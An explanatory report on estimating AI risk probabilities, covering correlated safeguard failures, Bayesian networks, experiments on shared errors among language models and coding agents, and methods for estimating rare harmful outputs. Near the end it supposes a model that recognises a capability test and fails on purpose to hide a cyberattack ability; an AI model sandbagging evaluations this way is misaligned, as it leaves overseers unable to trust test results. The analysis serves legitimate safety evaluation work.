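Suppose an attack has five steps, all of which must succeed, and an analyst isn't sure how much an AI model helps with them. The analyst thinks each step's success probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. If the values vary independently from step to step, the mean for each step is 0.3 and the attack's mean probability of success is 0.3⁵, or 0.0024. If all five steps have the same value, the attack's probability of success is equally likely to be 0.00001 (0.1⁵) or 0.03125 (0.5⁵). The mean is then 0.0156, more than six times as high.

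The two cases differ even more in the chance that the attack's true success probability exceeds 1%. If the values vary independently, this happens only when all five steps have the high value, which has a chance of one in 32. If they move together, the chance is one in two. An official who wants to be 95% sure that the success probability is below 1% would be satisfied in the first case but not the second, although the analyst's opinion of each step is the same in both.

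When the success probabilities of different steps are positively correlated, evidence about one step is also evidence about the others. In that case, if a criminal using the model succeeds at the first step, the probability of success at the second rises from 0.30 to 0.43. It would stay at 0.30 if the success probabilities varied independently.

AI capabilities are likely to be correlated. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues give the example that a model that is useful for creating malware is probably also useful for evading detection. Developers have mostly improved language models by general scaling, which raises performance on coding, planning and persuasion at the same time. An attacker may also use one model for every step, where a gang might previously have needed several specialists of varying quality. If an analyst uses one test of ability to estimate several steps, a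 flaw in that test will bias all the estimates in the same direction. The correlation need not be perfect, since a step such as bribing an employee may depend very little on the model.

Ignoring correlation can also make the estimate too high. Suppose the same five probabilities belong to five alternative routes, any one of which is enough. The chance that at least one works is 0.83 if the probabilities vary independently and 0.69 if they vary together, because the routes then tend to be all likely or all unlikely to work. A risk model with both required steps and alternative routes can therefore err in either direction if it ignores correlation.

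The number of attempts can also be correlated with their probability of success. Suppose an AI model leads to either 100 or 500 attempts a year, and each attempt has either a 1% or 5% chance of success, with both values equally likely in each case. If the two quantities are independent, the expected number of successes is 300 × 0.03, or 9. If the high values occur together and the low values occur together, it is 13. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more criminals would probably try when success is more likely, and that their cyber model omits this link.

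Their method does capture one source of correlation. Its Monte Carlo simulation recalculates the risk many times with randomly drawn values, and each run takes all its values from a single expert's estimates. A pessimistic expert's high estimates for different steps therefore stay together instead of being averaged with other experts' lower ones.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables, with arrows for direct influence and a table for each variable of its probabilities under every combination of its causes. Jackson and colleagues trace the method to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A small network for fraudulent email might have three variables: whether the message is convincing, whether the office has a new email filter, and whether an employee opens the message. The first two have arrows to the third, which has this table of invented probabilities.

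| Message | Office's filter | Probability that an employee opens the message |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing | Old | 0.30 |
| Convincing | New | 0.10 |
| Clumsy | Old | 0.08 |
| Clumsy | New | 0.01 |

If half of all messages are convincing and 60% of offices have the new filter, weighting the four rows gives a 10.9% chance that an employee opens a message. If AI raises the share of convincing messages to 90%, the chance rises to 16.6%. An analyst can also use the network to reason from effect to cause. If an employee has opened a message, the probability that it was convincing rises from 50% to 83%.

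Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. This network has no arrow between the message and the filter, which means that the share of messages that are convincing is the same in offices with old filters as in other offices. Suppose instead that criminals target offices with old filters, so that 80% of messages to those offices are convincing, compared with 30% of messages to the others. Half of all messages are still convincing, but the chance that an employee opens one rises from 10.9% to 12.5%.

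Conditional probability tables grow quickly as causes are added. A yes-or-no variable with two yes-or-no causes needs four probabilities, one with five causes needs 32, and one with ten needs 1,024. The tables also grow with the number of states. If a variable and its five causes have four states each, the table has 1,024 rows with three independent numbers in each. No expert could carefully estimate all of these, and most of the combinations will never have occurred.

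The arrows in a Bayesian network also can't form a loop. In the county, wrongful refusals and the appeals backlog affect each other, but the network can include an arrow in only one direction. An analyst can get around this by giving each week its own copy of the variables, so that refusals in the first week affect the backlog in the second. A year then needs 52 copies, and someone has to estimate how strongly each week affects the next.

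### Ways to use fewer numbers

Analysts have several shortcuts for representing dependence, and each gives something up.

| Method | What the analyst must supply | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy-OR gate | One probability for each cause, plus a leak term | Causes that strengthen or block each other |
| Common parent node | The probability of a shared cause, and its effect on each event | Shared causes that nobody has identified |
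| Copula | A mathematical form and the strength of the dependence | Why the events go together |

A noisy-OR gate assumes that each cause can produce the effect independently of the others. The effect is absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it, so an analyst multiplies those chances of failure and subtracts the product from 1 to get the probability of the effect. Ten causes then need ten probabilities instead of 1,024, or eleven with a leak term for causes missing from the list.

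In the email example, the gate gives the wrong probability for the most important row, where the message is convincing and the filter is old. The leak term is 0.01, the chance that an employee opens a clumsy message behind a new filter. To match the table's two middle rows, a convincing message must have a 0.091 chance of causing the employee to open it, and an old filter a 0.071 chance. When both are present, the gate gives 1 − (0.99 × 0.909 × 0.929), or 0.16, but the table has 0.30. In the table, a convincing message and an old filter are much more dangerous together than their separate effects would suggest, and a noisy-OR gate cannot represent that.

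A common parent node represents a shared cause as its own variable. Suppose 2% of dangerous requests are of a kind that the developer's training examples didn't cover. Each of the developer's three safeguards fails on 30% of these unfamiliar requests and 0.4% of familiar ones, and within each group the failures are independent. Each safeguard still fails on about one in 100 requests overall, but all three fail together with probability 0.02 × 0.3³ + 0.98 × 0.004³, or about one in 1,850. Once the first safeguard has failed, the request is probably unfamiliar, so the second safeguard's chance of failure rises from 1% to 18%.

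*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the general statistical rule for dependent failures, applying earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee to AI systems that check each other. The probability that two systems both fail equals the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive when the same cases tend to be hard for both. In the paper's example, the product for two safeguards is about one in 10,000, but they fail together about 18 times as often. Ghanem proposes measuring this ratio directly for an AI system that writes software and another that checks it, by comparing how often the checker misses flaws introduced by the writer with how often it misses flaws from an independent source.

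A common parent helps only when the analyst can name the shared cause. Otherwise, the analyst can link the quantities with a copula, a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one while leaving each of them unchanged. Murray and colleagues describe copulas but left them out of their cyber model for simplicity.

The choice of copula can matter as much as the strength of the dependence. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 requests and the correlation is set to 0.5, the most common form, the Gaussian copula, implies that they fail together about once in 775 requests. Another standard form, the Student's t copula with four degrees of freedom, makes extreme events more likely to coincide and implies about one joint failure in 350 requests. An analyst would need records of many joint failures to tell which form is right, and a developer with good safeguards should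 have very few.

The number of correlations soon becomes unmanageable as parameters are added. Five parameters have 10 pairs, and ten have 45. The analyst also can't choose the correlations freely. If A has a correlation of 0.9 with B, and B has a correlation of 0.9 with C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. According to Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper, most current AI risk models assume that parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. Jackson and colleagues also warn that the extra parameters needed to model dependence can be so uncertain that adding them defeats the purpose. They consider this a strong practical argument for models with few parameters.

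### The Berkeley proposal

The fullest proposal for using Bayesian networks to set AI risk thresholds is the January 2026 Berkeley review by Jackson and colleagues. They start with a threshold in words, which is crossed when AI changes attackers' methods so much that defence and recovery can't keep up, or when the change is rapid or dramatic. They then break this down into measurable variables about attackers, such as the quality of AI-written text, and about defenders, such as email filtering. The finished network would give a probability for each level of cyber risk ("Low", "Medium", "High" or "Intolerable") and would update these probabilities as new test results and incident reports arrived.

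The review uses phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up information or access) as a case study. The final variable in its illustrative network is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The review also collects figures that could inform the network's variables. For example, industry records show 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. In a 2024 experiment by Heiding and others, 54% of recipients clicked on links in messages from an automated AI system, compared with 12% for traditional phishing messages. An AI model in the same study detected 97.25% of phishing messages without any false alarms.

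If 2.75% of AI-written messages get past the detector and 54% of recipients click, about 1.5% of messages succeed, assuming the two events are independent. But messages that get past the detector may also be more convincing to people. If every message that got through led to a click, the success rate would be 2.75%, and if the detector missed only clumsy messages, it could be close to zero. Because the experiment measured the two rates separately, a network would need data on how people respond to the particular messages that the detector misses.

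In their case study, Jackson and colleagues did not estimate the chance that a real AI model crosses the threshold. Their network shows only which variables matter and how they might be connected. They built some toy networks and found plenty of relevant information, but extracting and combining it would take a great deal of work. They conclude that no standard method yet exists for turning the results of AI evaluations into probabilities.

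Jackson and colleagues argue for trying anyway, partly because Bayesian networks have worked in other fields with little data. Analysts have used them to model ship collisions, which are rare, and domino effects in chemical plants, where a small failure in one unit spreads to others. These successes are encouraging, but in a network that models phishing, both the arrows and the probabilities may go out of date as criminals and office workers change their behaviour. Jackson and colleagues stress that the structure of such a network would need regular review.

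### What experiments have found

Software engineers were the first to test directly whether separately built systems fail independently. Since the 1970s, some had proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the computer acts on the majority output. The method's reliability depends on the teams making different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, working without discussing the task with each other, each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random inputs.

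The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict. In a later study of the same programs, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that a few kinds of mistake accounted for most of the joint failures. Programmers with similar training had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem, mainly some of the geometry.

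In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They used the original specification and produced 69 programs with different combinations of agent, underlying model and programming language. Forty-eight passed a screening test and were then run on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Among the 21 programs that failed at least once, 158 pairs came from different agents, and in 87 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

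Most of the failures came from one mistake. The specification required the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger if the points form a long, flat triangle. Another problem was an ambiguity in the specification, which using a different AI model does not fix. Similarly, if a developer builds three filters from the same written policy, all three will share any gap in the policy.

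Majority voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the method is useful. However, much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. The 95th percentile barely changed, from 429 failures for single programs to 419 for groups of three. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on fewer than one of the million inputs. Dividing 131 by 387 gives a rough equivalent of β for these programs. It is about a third, much higher than the 5% in the safeguard example.

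The result doesn't depend on that one program specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems across five languages. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs of programs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. Having five programs vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. That share fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the model's instructions made almost no difference.

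The dependence was stronger on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, where about 72% of pairs failed together more often than chance would predict. An analyst who measured dependence only on everyday inputs would therefore underestimate it in the unusual conditions that tend to cause accidents. The comparison also assumes that all tests of one type are equally hard, so some of the measured dependence arises because some tests are harder than others. This matters to someone studying how models resemble each other, but not to someone relying on a vote among them, because the vote fails in either case.

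Language models also share wrong answers on tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on a standard set of tests. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Chance would give 33% if there were three equally likely wrong options. Coming from the same company raised the rate by only about two percentage points, so buying models from two companies may do little to prevent shared errors. Ghanem suggests that models share errors because different companies train them on much of the same public text and code.

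In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The weaker models explain some of that gap, but if 15 models failed independently and each was right only 75% of the time, their majority would be right on about 98% of questions. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so the models did differ, but not in a way that made a majority vote more accurate than the best model.

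Different models can also make the same mistakes consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all answered 6 of 46 difficult science questions wrongly. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both usually gave it consistently. With so few questions, chance or faulty questions could explain the overlap. Even so, a developer that treats agreement between two companies' models as confirmation needs some evidence that the models make different errors.

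Researchers disagree about whether models' errors become more correlated as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong, and Ghanem cites similar findings by Goel and others. But Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways on code. The conflict could come from the different tests, because two strong models that both miss an exam question may have met a trick option or a mistake in the answer key, whereas a program can fail in many ways. Nogueira and colleagues also tested mostly small or older models. An analyst can't safely assume that dependence will grow or shrink with the next generation.

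None of these experiments measured the safeguards that protect against a catastrophe. The closest work on those safeguards is theoretical. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers whether seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended would fail under each of seven general conditions. The techniques include training on human ratings and having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. The conditions include a sudden jump in AI capability and a developer's unwillingness to accept the higher cost or lower performance of a safe system, which could lead the developer to abandon several techniques at once.

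They tentatively conclude that many failure conditions are shared, although the techniques vary a good deal. To show why this matters, they imagine ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, and one in ten if they always coincide. The paper relies on the two researchers' judgement and assigns no probabilities to the overlaps, so it doesn't establish where the real techniques lie between these extremes.

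The argument is still useful for deciding which research to fund. Suppose an existing safeguard fails once in 100 uses. Adding a second that fails equally often, and always on the same occasions, provides no extra protection. Adding one that fails once in ten, independently of the first, reduces the probability of joint failure from one in 100 to one in 1,000. Dung and Mai therefore argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique that fails in different circumstances. For software, Ghanem similarly argues for adding conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs, which don't share a language model's blind spots for the kinds of fault they cover.

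### Guessed parameters or bounds

An analyst usually has to report a figure without a good measurement of dependence. Suppose a regulator requires that the developer's three safeguards all fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests. The Fréchet bounds of 0 and 1 in 100 fall on either side of this limit, so they don't establish whether the developer complies. A β of 5% gives 1 in 2,000, which passes, while a β of a third, as in the coding experiment, gives 1 in 300, which fails. The result changes at a β of about 10%, so the analyst could at least report that value and the evidence for being above or below it.

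This becomes harder as the limit gets stricter. For a limit of one in 100,000, β would have to be below about 0.1%. Butler and Finelli's NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that where failures must be extremely rare, neither experiments nor subjective arguments can justify assuming independence. An AI developer can run far more automated tests than an aircraft designer could, but hundreds of thousands of test requests would establish the joint failure rate only for attackers whose requests resemble the tests.

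Jackson and colleagues suggest in a workshop paper that the choice depends on the purpose. Enforcing a limit may require cautious assumptions and upper bounds, while a rougher estimate may be enough to decide which safeguard to improve first. But a regulator that relies on upper bounds would give developers no credit for adding backups. If each safeguard fails once in 100 times, the upper bound on the chance that they all fail is one in 100, whether there is one safeguard or ten. Using guessed values of β would give credit for backups, but it would also reward developers for guessing low.

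## Estimating probabilities from tests and few or no accidents

The failure rate of one in 100 for each of the developer's safeguards was invented. A real developer would have to measure it, and the better a safeguard is, the more often a test ends without a failure. For the worst harms, there may also be no accidents to count, so an analyst often has to estimate the probability of something that has never happened.

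### When every test passes

If a developer sends an AI model 10,000 test requests and it handles all of them safely, the observed failure rate is zero, but a model that fails once in 100,000 requests would also pass this test nine times out of ten. If the model fails on each request independently with probability p, the chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls below 5% when pn exceeds about 3, which makes failure rates above about 3/n implausible. This 95% upper bound is about 3 in 10,000 here. A model with that failure rate would fail 300,000 times a day if it handled a billion requests a day.

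An analyst who wants a single estimate instead of a bound can use Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record, or Jeffreys's rule, which adds half of each.

| Method | Failure rate after n clean tests | After 10,000 clean tests | Failures a day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jeffreys | 0.5/(n + 1) | 0.5 in 10,000 | 50,000 |
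| Laplace | 1/(n + 2) | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 95% upper bound | About 3/n | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |

The last three rows differ by at most a factor of six, but a false assumption can change the bound by much more. If the developer produced its 10,000 requests by making 100 small variations on each of 100 templates, the model may handle all the variations on a template the same way. If it does, the test provides little more evidence than 100 independent requests would, and the bound rises to about 3%.

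Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. A model that fails on 3 in 10,000 requests has a 5% chance of completing a 10,000-request test without a failure. If a developer tests 20 slightly different versions, all with that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. An official should therefore ask how many versions the developer tested before one passed.

### Short records

Laplace's and Jeffreys's rules are both Bayesian. They start from a prior, a probability distribution describing what the analyst believes before seeing the evidence, and update it with that evidence. An analyst with a more definite opinion can also express it as imaginary data. For example, a prior of "one failure in 10" counts as ten earlier trials, one of which failed. The table compares four priors after four years without a catastrophe (counting each year as one trial) and after 10,000 tests without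 a failure.

| Prior | Yearly probability after 4 clean years | Failure rate after 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1 in 6 | 1 in 10,002 |
| Jeffreys | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20,002 |
| One failure in 10 | 1 in 14 | 1 in 10,010 |
| One failure in 1,000 | 1 in 1,004 | 1 in 11,000 |

The four analysts' estimates agree to within a factor of two after 10,000 tests but differ by a factor of more than 160 after four years, almost entirely because the analysts started with different beliefs. The four-year record alone rules out very little, since it only gives an upper bound of 53% a year. This bound comes from the exact formula because 3/n is too inaccurate for so few trials.

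Four years of AI without a catastrophe may be even weaker evidence than that, because the years are not equivalent trials. Models in the fourth year are far more capable than those in the first, and more people use them. An analyst who reports a low yearly probability of catastrophe is therefore mostly reporting a prior, whether from a fault tree or from experts, and should defend it as a prior.

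### Rates too low to test

It is impractical to test whether a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 34 years with ten thousand copies running in parallel. In a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments could not establish such low failure rates for software.

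Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. Someone who starts with no useful prior belief and sees a program run for t hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of lasting another t hours. They would need to have seen nearly a billion hours of safe operation, or have other strong evidence, to expect a billion more.

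AI developers are better placed in one respect, because they can test a language model much faster than real time. Three billion short answers at a tenth of a cent each would cost $3 million, which a large developer could afford. But the answers must also be judged. An automated judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would leave people with 300,000 false alarms to check, and if it also missed half of the real failures, the upper bound on the failure probability would double. Testing an AI agent would cost much more, since three billion long tasks at $10 each would come to $30 billion, and the developer would have to repeat the tests for its next model.

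Ordinary use has supplied enough evidence to estimate the risk from driverless cars, at least for common harms. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, and the company's analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 such crashes over the same distance and Waymo had 180. Chance would rarely change Waymo's count by more than 26, so the reduction would lie between about 79% and 85%. The main doubt would be whether the human drivers were comparable.

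The same mileage is much less informative about deaths. The United States has roughly one traffic death per 100 million miles, so we would expect human drivers to cause about three over that distance. Even a record with no deaths would give an upper bound on the death rate of 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is too high to show that the cars are safer in this respect. This method is far too weak to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that happens once in decades.

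### Getting more from little evidence

Near misses are much more common than disasters, and they provide some of the same information. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme to study "precursors", events at nuclear plants that could have damaged the reactor core. For each precursor, analysts calculate the probability that it would have damaged the core, given the safeguards that were still working.

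Suppose the hospitals in one region go two years without an attacker encrypting any patient records. In that time, criminals take over an administrator's account 12 times, and staff stop them every time. If staff fail in one such case out of ten, as in the earlier event tree, six takeovers a year imply 0.6 successful attacks a year. This estimate depends heavily on the one-in-ten figure. The 12 cases alone give a 95% upper bound of 22% on the staff's failure rate, which at six takeovers a year means a bound of 1.3 successful attacks a year. That is only slightly below the bound of 1.5 obtained from the two years without a successful attack.

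Near misses therefore help most when an analyst can measure the remaining steps separately. If the hospitals run 200 drills and staff fail to stop the intruders in 10 of them, the estimate falls to 0.3 attacks a year and rests on much better evidence. AI developers have no equivalent of these drills for the most serious precursors. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an analyst would need to estimate the probability that such a break-in leads to mass deaths or enormous losses, but there are no comparable cases to base an estimate on.

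An analyst can also get more evidence by pooling results from similar systems. Suppose five developers each test a filter on 2,000 dangerous requests, and the filters miss 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 of them. The best filter's estimated failure rate is zero if the filters are treated separately, and 10 in 10,000 if all five are treated as identical. Partial pooling gives an answer in between, moving each estimate closer to the average when chance explains more of the variation in results. Here the results vary only slightly more than chance would explain, so the estimates stay close to the average, at about 8 in 10,000 for the best filter and 12 in 10,000 for the worst. With only five filters, the right amount of pooling is uncertain, and the method misleads if one filter works on a different principle from the rest.

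Bayesian updating also lets an analyst combine a risk model's prediction with the record of later events. The event tree for hospitals without AI predicted 1.2 successful attacks a year. Suppose the analyst gives this prediction the same weight as 2.5 years of records, which would contain three attacks at that rate. Four attacks happen in the next year. Adding the real record to the imaginary one gives seven attacks in 3.5 years, or a new estimate of 2 a year. If the analyst had given the prediction the weight of 25 years of records, the same four attacks would have raised the estimate only to 1.3.

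This arithmetic is exact if attacks occur independently and a gamma distribution describes the analyst's uncertainty. If all four attacks came from one flaw in software that the hospitals share, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. An analyst should also write down how much weight the prediction gets before the new year begins, because it is easy to decide afterwards that it deserved more or less.

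### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Researchers have developed ways to estimate language model failure rates that are too low to measure by ordinary sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defined the problem and tested four methods on very small models. Wu and Hilton fed the models eight kinds of random text, such as fragments of computer code, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. They found the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then picked tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000 and allowed each method only 65,536 runs, in which plain sampling would almost always find nothing.

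The most successful approach was importance sampling, in which the analyst makes the failure artificially common and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose a model fails only on requests that contain an odd word, which appears in one request in 100,000. The analyst draws 1,000 requests from a special set in which one in ten contains the word, and the model fails on 30 of them. The word was 10,000 times too common, so each failure counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The estimate is 30/1,000 ÷ 10,000, or three in a million. With plain sampling, the analyst would need a million requests, on average, to find three failures.

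Importance sampling needs inputs that cause the failure, and if the search finds none, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried to extrapolate from the model's internal activity. One of their methods splits the internal state recorded in each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 recorded states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which can be as wrong as assuming that safeguards fail independently.

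Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied how likely the riskiest request is to get a harmful answer when a model receives far more requests than anyone tested. A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so even a request it normally refuses has some small probability of getting a harmful answer. They measured this probability for each test request and looked at how the highest value grew with the number of requests.

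Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The largest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. The forecasts use the Gumbel pattern, in which the exponent in the riskiest request's probability shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In this invented example, it shrinks by a third.

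| Number of requests | Highest probability of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, or 1 in a million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10^(−2.67), or about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^(−1.78), or about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

They fitted the trend to the ten riskiest requests in each test set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 72% across all the combinations of models and test sizes they tried. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false reassurance. Their method was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

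The forecasts never covered more than 1,000 times as many requests as the tests did. Going from 1,000 test requests to a billion uses a day would extend the line by a factor of a million, so a small error in its slope would have a large effect on the forecast. In most of their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues also measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, which takes little computation but leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

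### Savings and errors in the 2026 studies

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, avoided that shortcut by judging complete answers. They first asked five openly available models each of 313 harmful questions 10,000 times. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but over 10,000 attempts it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A safety test that asked each question once would have missed nearly all the questions that can produce a harmful answer.

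Asking every question 10,000 times takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sampled answers from that version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the unsafe version. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. To check accuracy, they compared their results with 10,000 plain samples, leaving out questions for which those samples contained no harmful answer. By the 3/n bound, finding no harmful answers in 10,000 samples gives only an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000, so much lower estimates remain largely unchecked.

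The probability of a harmful answer can depend heavily on how a question is worded. The researchers had another AI model rephrase each question 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one question, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully was about 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the riskiest rephrasing. An estimate for one wording is therefore almost useless on its own. But with estimates for 30% of the rephrased questions, the researchers could predict fairly well how likely the other 70% were to include one above a given level of risk.

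For much rarer events, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrained a copy of the model to produce the event more often while otherwise staying close to the original. For most tests, the event was the appearance of a particular word, because they could calculate its true rate independently. Estimating a one-in-a-billion probability with an error of around 10% would take about 100 billion samples from the original model. For events rarer than one in 10 million on the small model GPT-2, 128 samples from the retrained copy were enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true rate, on average. For events between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method, including retraining, used less than an 800th of the computing power needed to sample the original model.

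The savings shrank for more complicated events. The method cut computing by at most 35-fold when three words had to appear in a fixed order, and by at most 11-fold when they could appear in any order. For an event that happened about 3 times in 1,000, retraining made the method use 59 times as much computing as plain sampling. More seriously, the retrained copy may learn only some of the routes to a failure. The samples can then look consistent while the estimate is far too low, and Yang and colleagues point out that the observed weights can't reveal a route that never appears.

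An analyst can also split a rare event into stages. A failure with a probability of one in a million might consist of six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous stage has happened. A thousand samples at each stage, or 6,000 in total, would give a usable estimate, whereas 6,000 ordinary samples would almost certainly contain no failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to answers while the model is still writing them. At several points, the method sorts the unfinished answers into groups, makes extra copies of those that seem to be heading towards a failure, and drops some of the others.

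Suppose 10 out of 1,000 unfinished answers look worrying. The analyst could replace those 10 with 500 copies and keep 500 of the remaining 990. The worrying answers made up 1% of the total, so the 500 copies share that 1% and each counts for 1/50,000 of the total. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the analyst sorts the answers, though poor sorting makes it more variable. To identify worrying answers, they use the model's own internal activity, which avoids training a second model.

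*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied a staged method to Wu and Hilton's test and compared it with the earlier methods. Importance sampling over inputs often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest events. The method that recombines internal states overestimated probabilities, especially for the rarest events. The staged method's estimates were closer to the true values on average but more scattered.

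The best method depended on how Parulekar and Liu scored errors. The scoring rule from the 2024 study penalises an estimate ten times too low nearly five times as heavily as one ten times too high, and under that rule the recombining method scored best. When errors in either direction were penalised about equally, the staged method scored best or tied for best. A regulator that mainly fears missing a catastrophe might therefore prefer a method known to overestimate, but it should choose the method before seeing any results.

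Most of these methods require access to the model's internals, which an outside assessor may not have. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) only requires sending requests and reading the answers. It uses a separate model to generate random requests and moves in stages towards those that cause very long or repetitive answers. Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. The results depended strongly on which separate model generated the requests. Eshra and colleagues describe their probabilities as controlled reference measures, useful for comparing models, and not estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

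### From a measured failure rate to real harm

A failure rate applies to the set of requests on which it was measured. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a way to make that set more like real use. The developer takes past conversations with identifying details removed, has the new model write the next reply, and counts the bad replies. The developer can publish the resulting rates as a forecast and compare them with what users encounter after release. Tasks in which the model uses tools are the hardest to replay, because the developer has to reconstruct the files, websites or databases as they were. Counting alone also misses very rare failures, and past conversations may not include the new tasks people give a more capable model.

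Past conversations are a poorer guide to future failures when some users deliberately misuse a model. *SCARCE* (2026) proposes estimating the failure rate across all users, given a stated share of adversaries. Suppose one user in 1,000 is trying to misuse a model and gets a harmful answer to 2% of requests, while other users get one to only one request in a million. If all users send equally many requests, adversaries account for 95% of the harmful answers. Doubling their share would nearly double the overall rate even though the model hasn't changed, so an analyst needs separate evidence for that share.

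Adversaries can also keep trying and learn from each refusal, as in the phishing example, but Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who did not adapt. Deliberately trying to break a model gives better evidence that a weakness exists, but it doesn't show how often anyone would find it.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, a concern that participants raised in the workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can carry out a certain cyberattack. A test detects the ability 80% of the time, and a model without it passes by luck 5% of the time. If the model fails the test, the probability that it has the ability falls to 2.3%. But if a capable model would recognise the test half of the time and fail on purpose, the probability falls only to 6.6%. If it would recognise every test and fail on purpose, failure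 would be no evidence of safety. Running more tests of the same kind would not help, since the model would recognise those too.

Even an honest test result applies only to the model tested. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, about a simulated company network it had built to test hacking ability. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never taken over the network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every run they completed. If Sol had failed 100 times, the upper bound on its success rate would have been 3%, but an analyst could have learned almost nothing about either Astra model from that figure.

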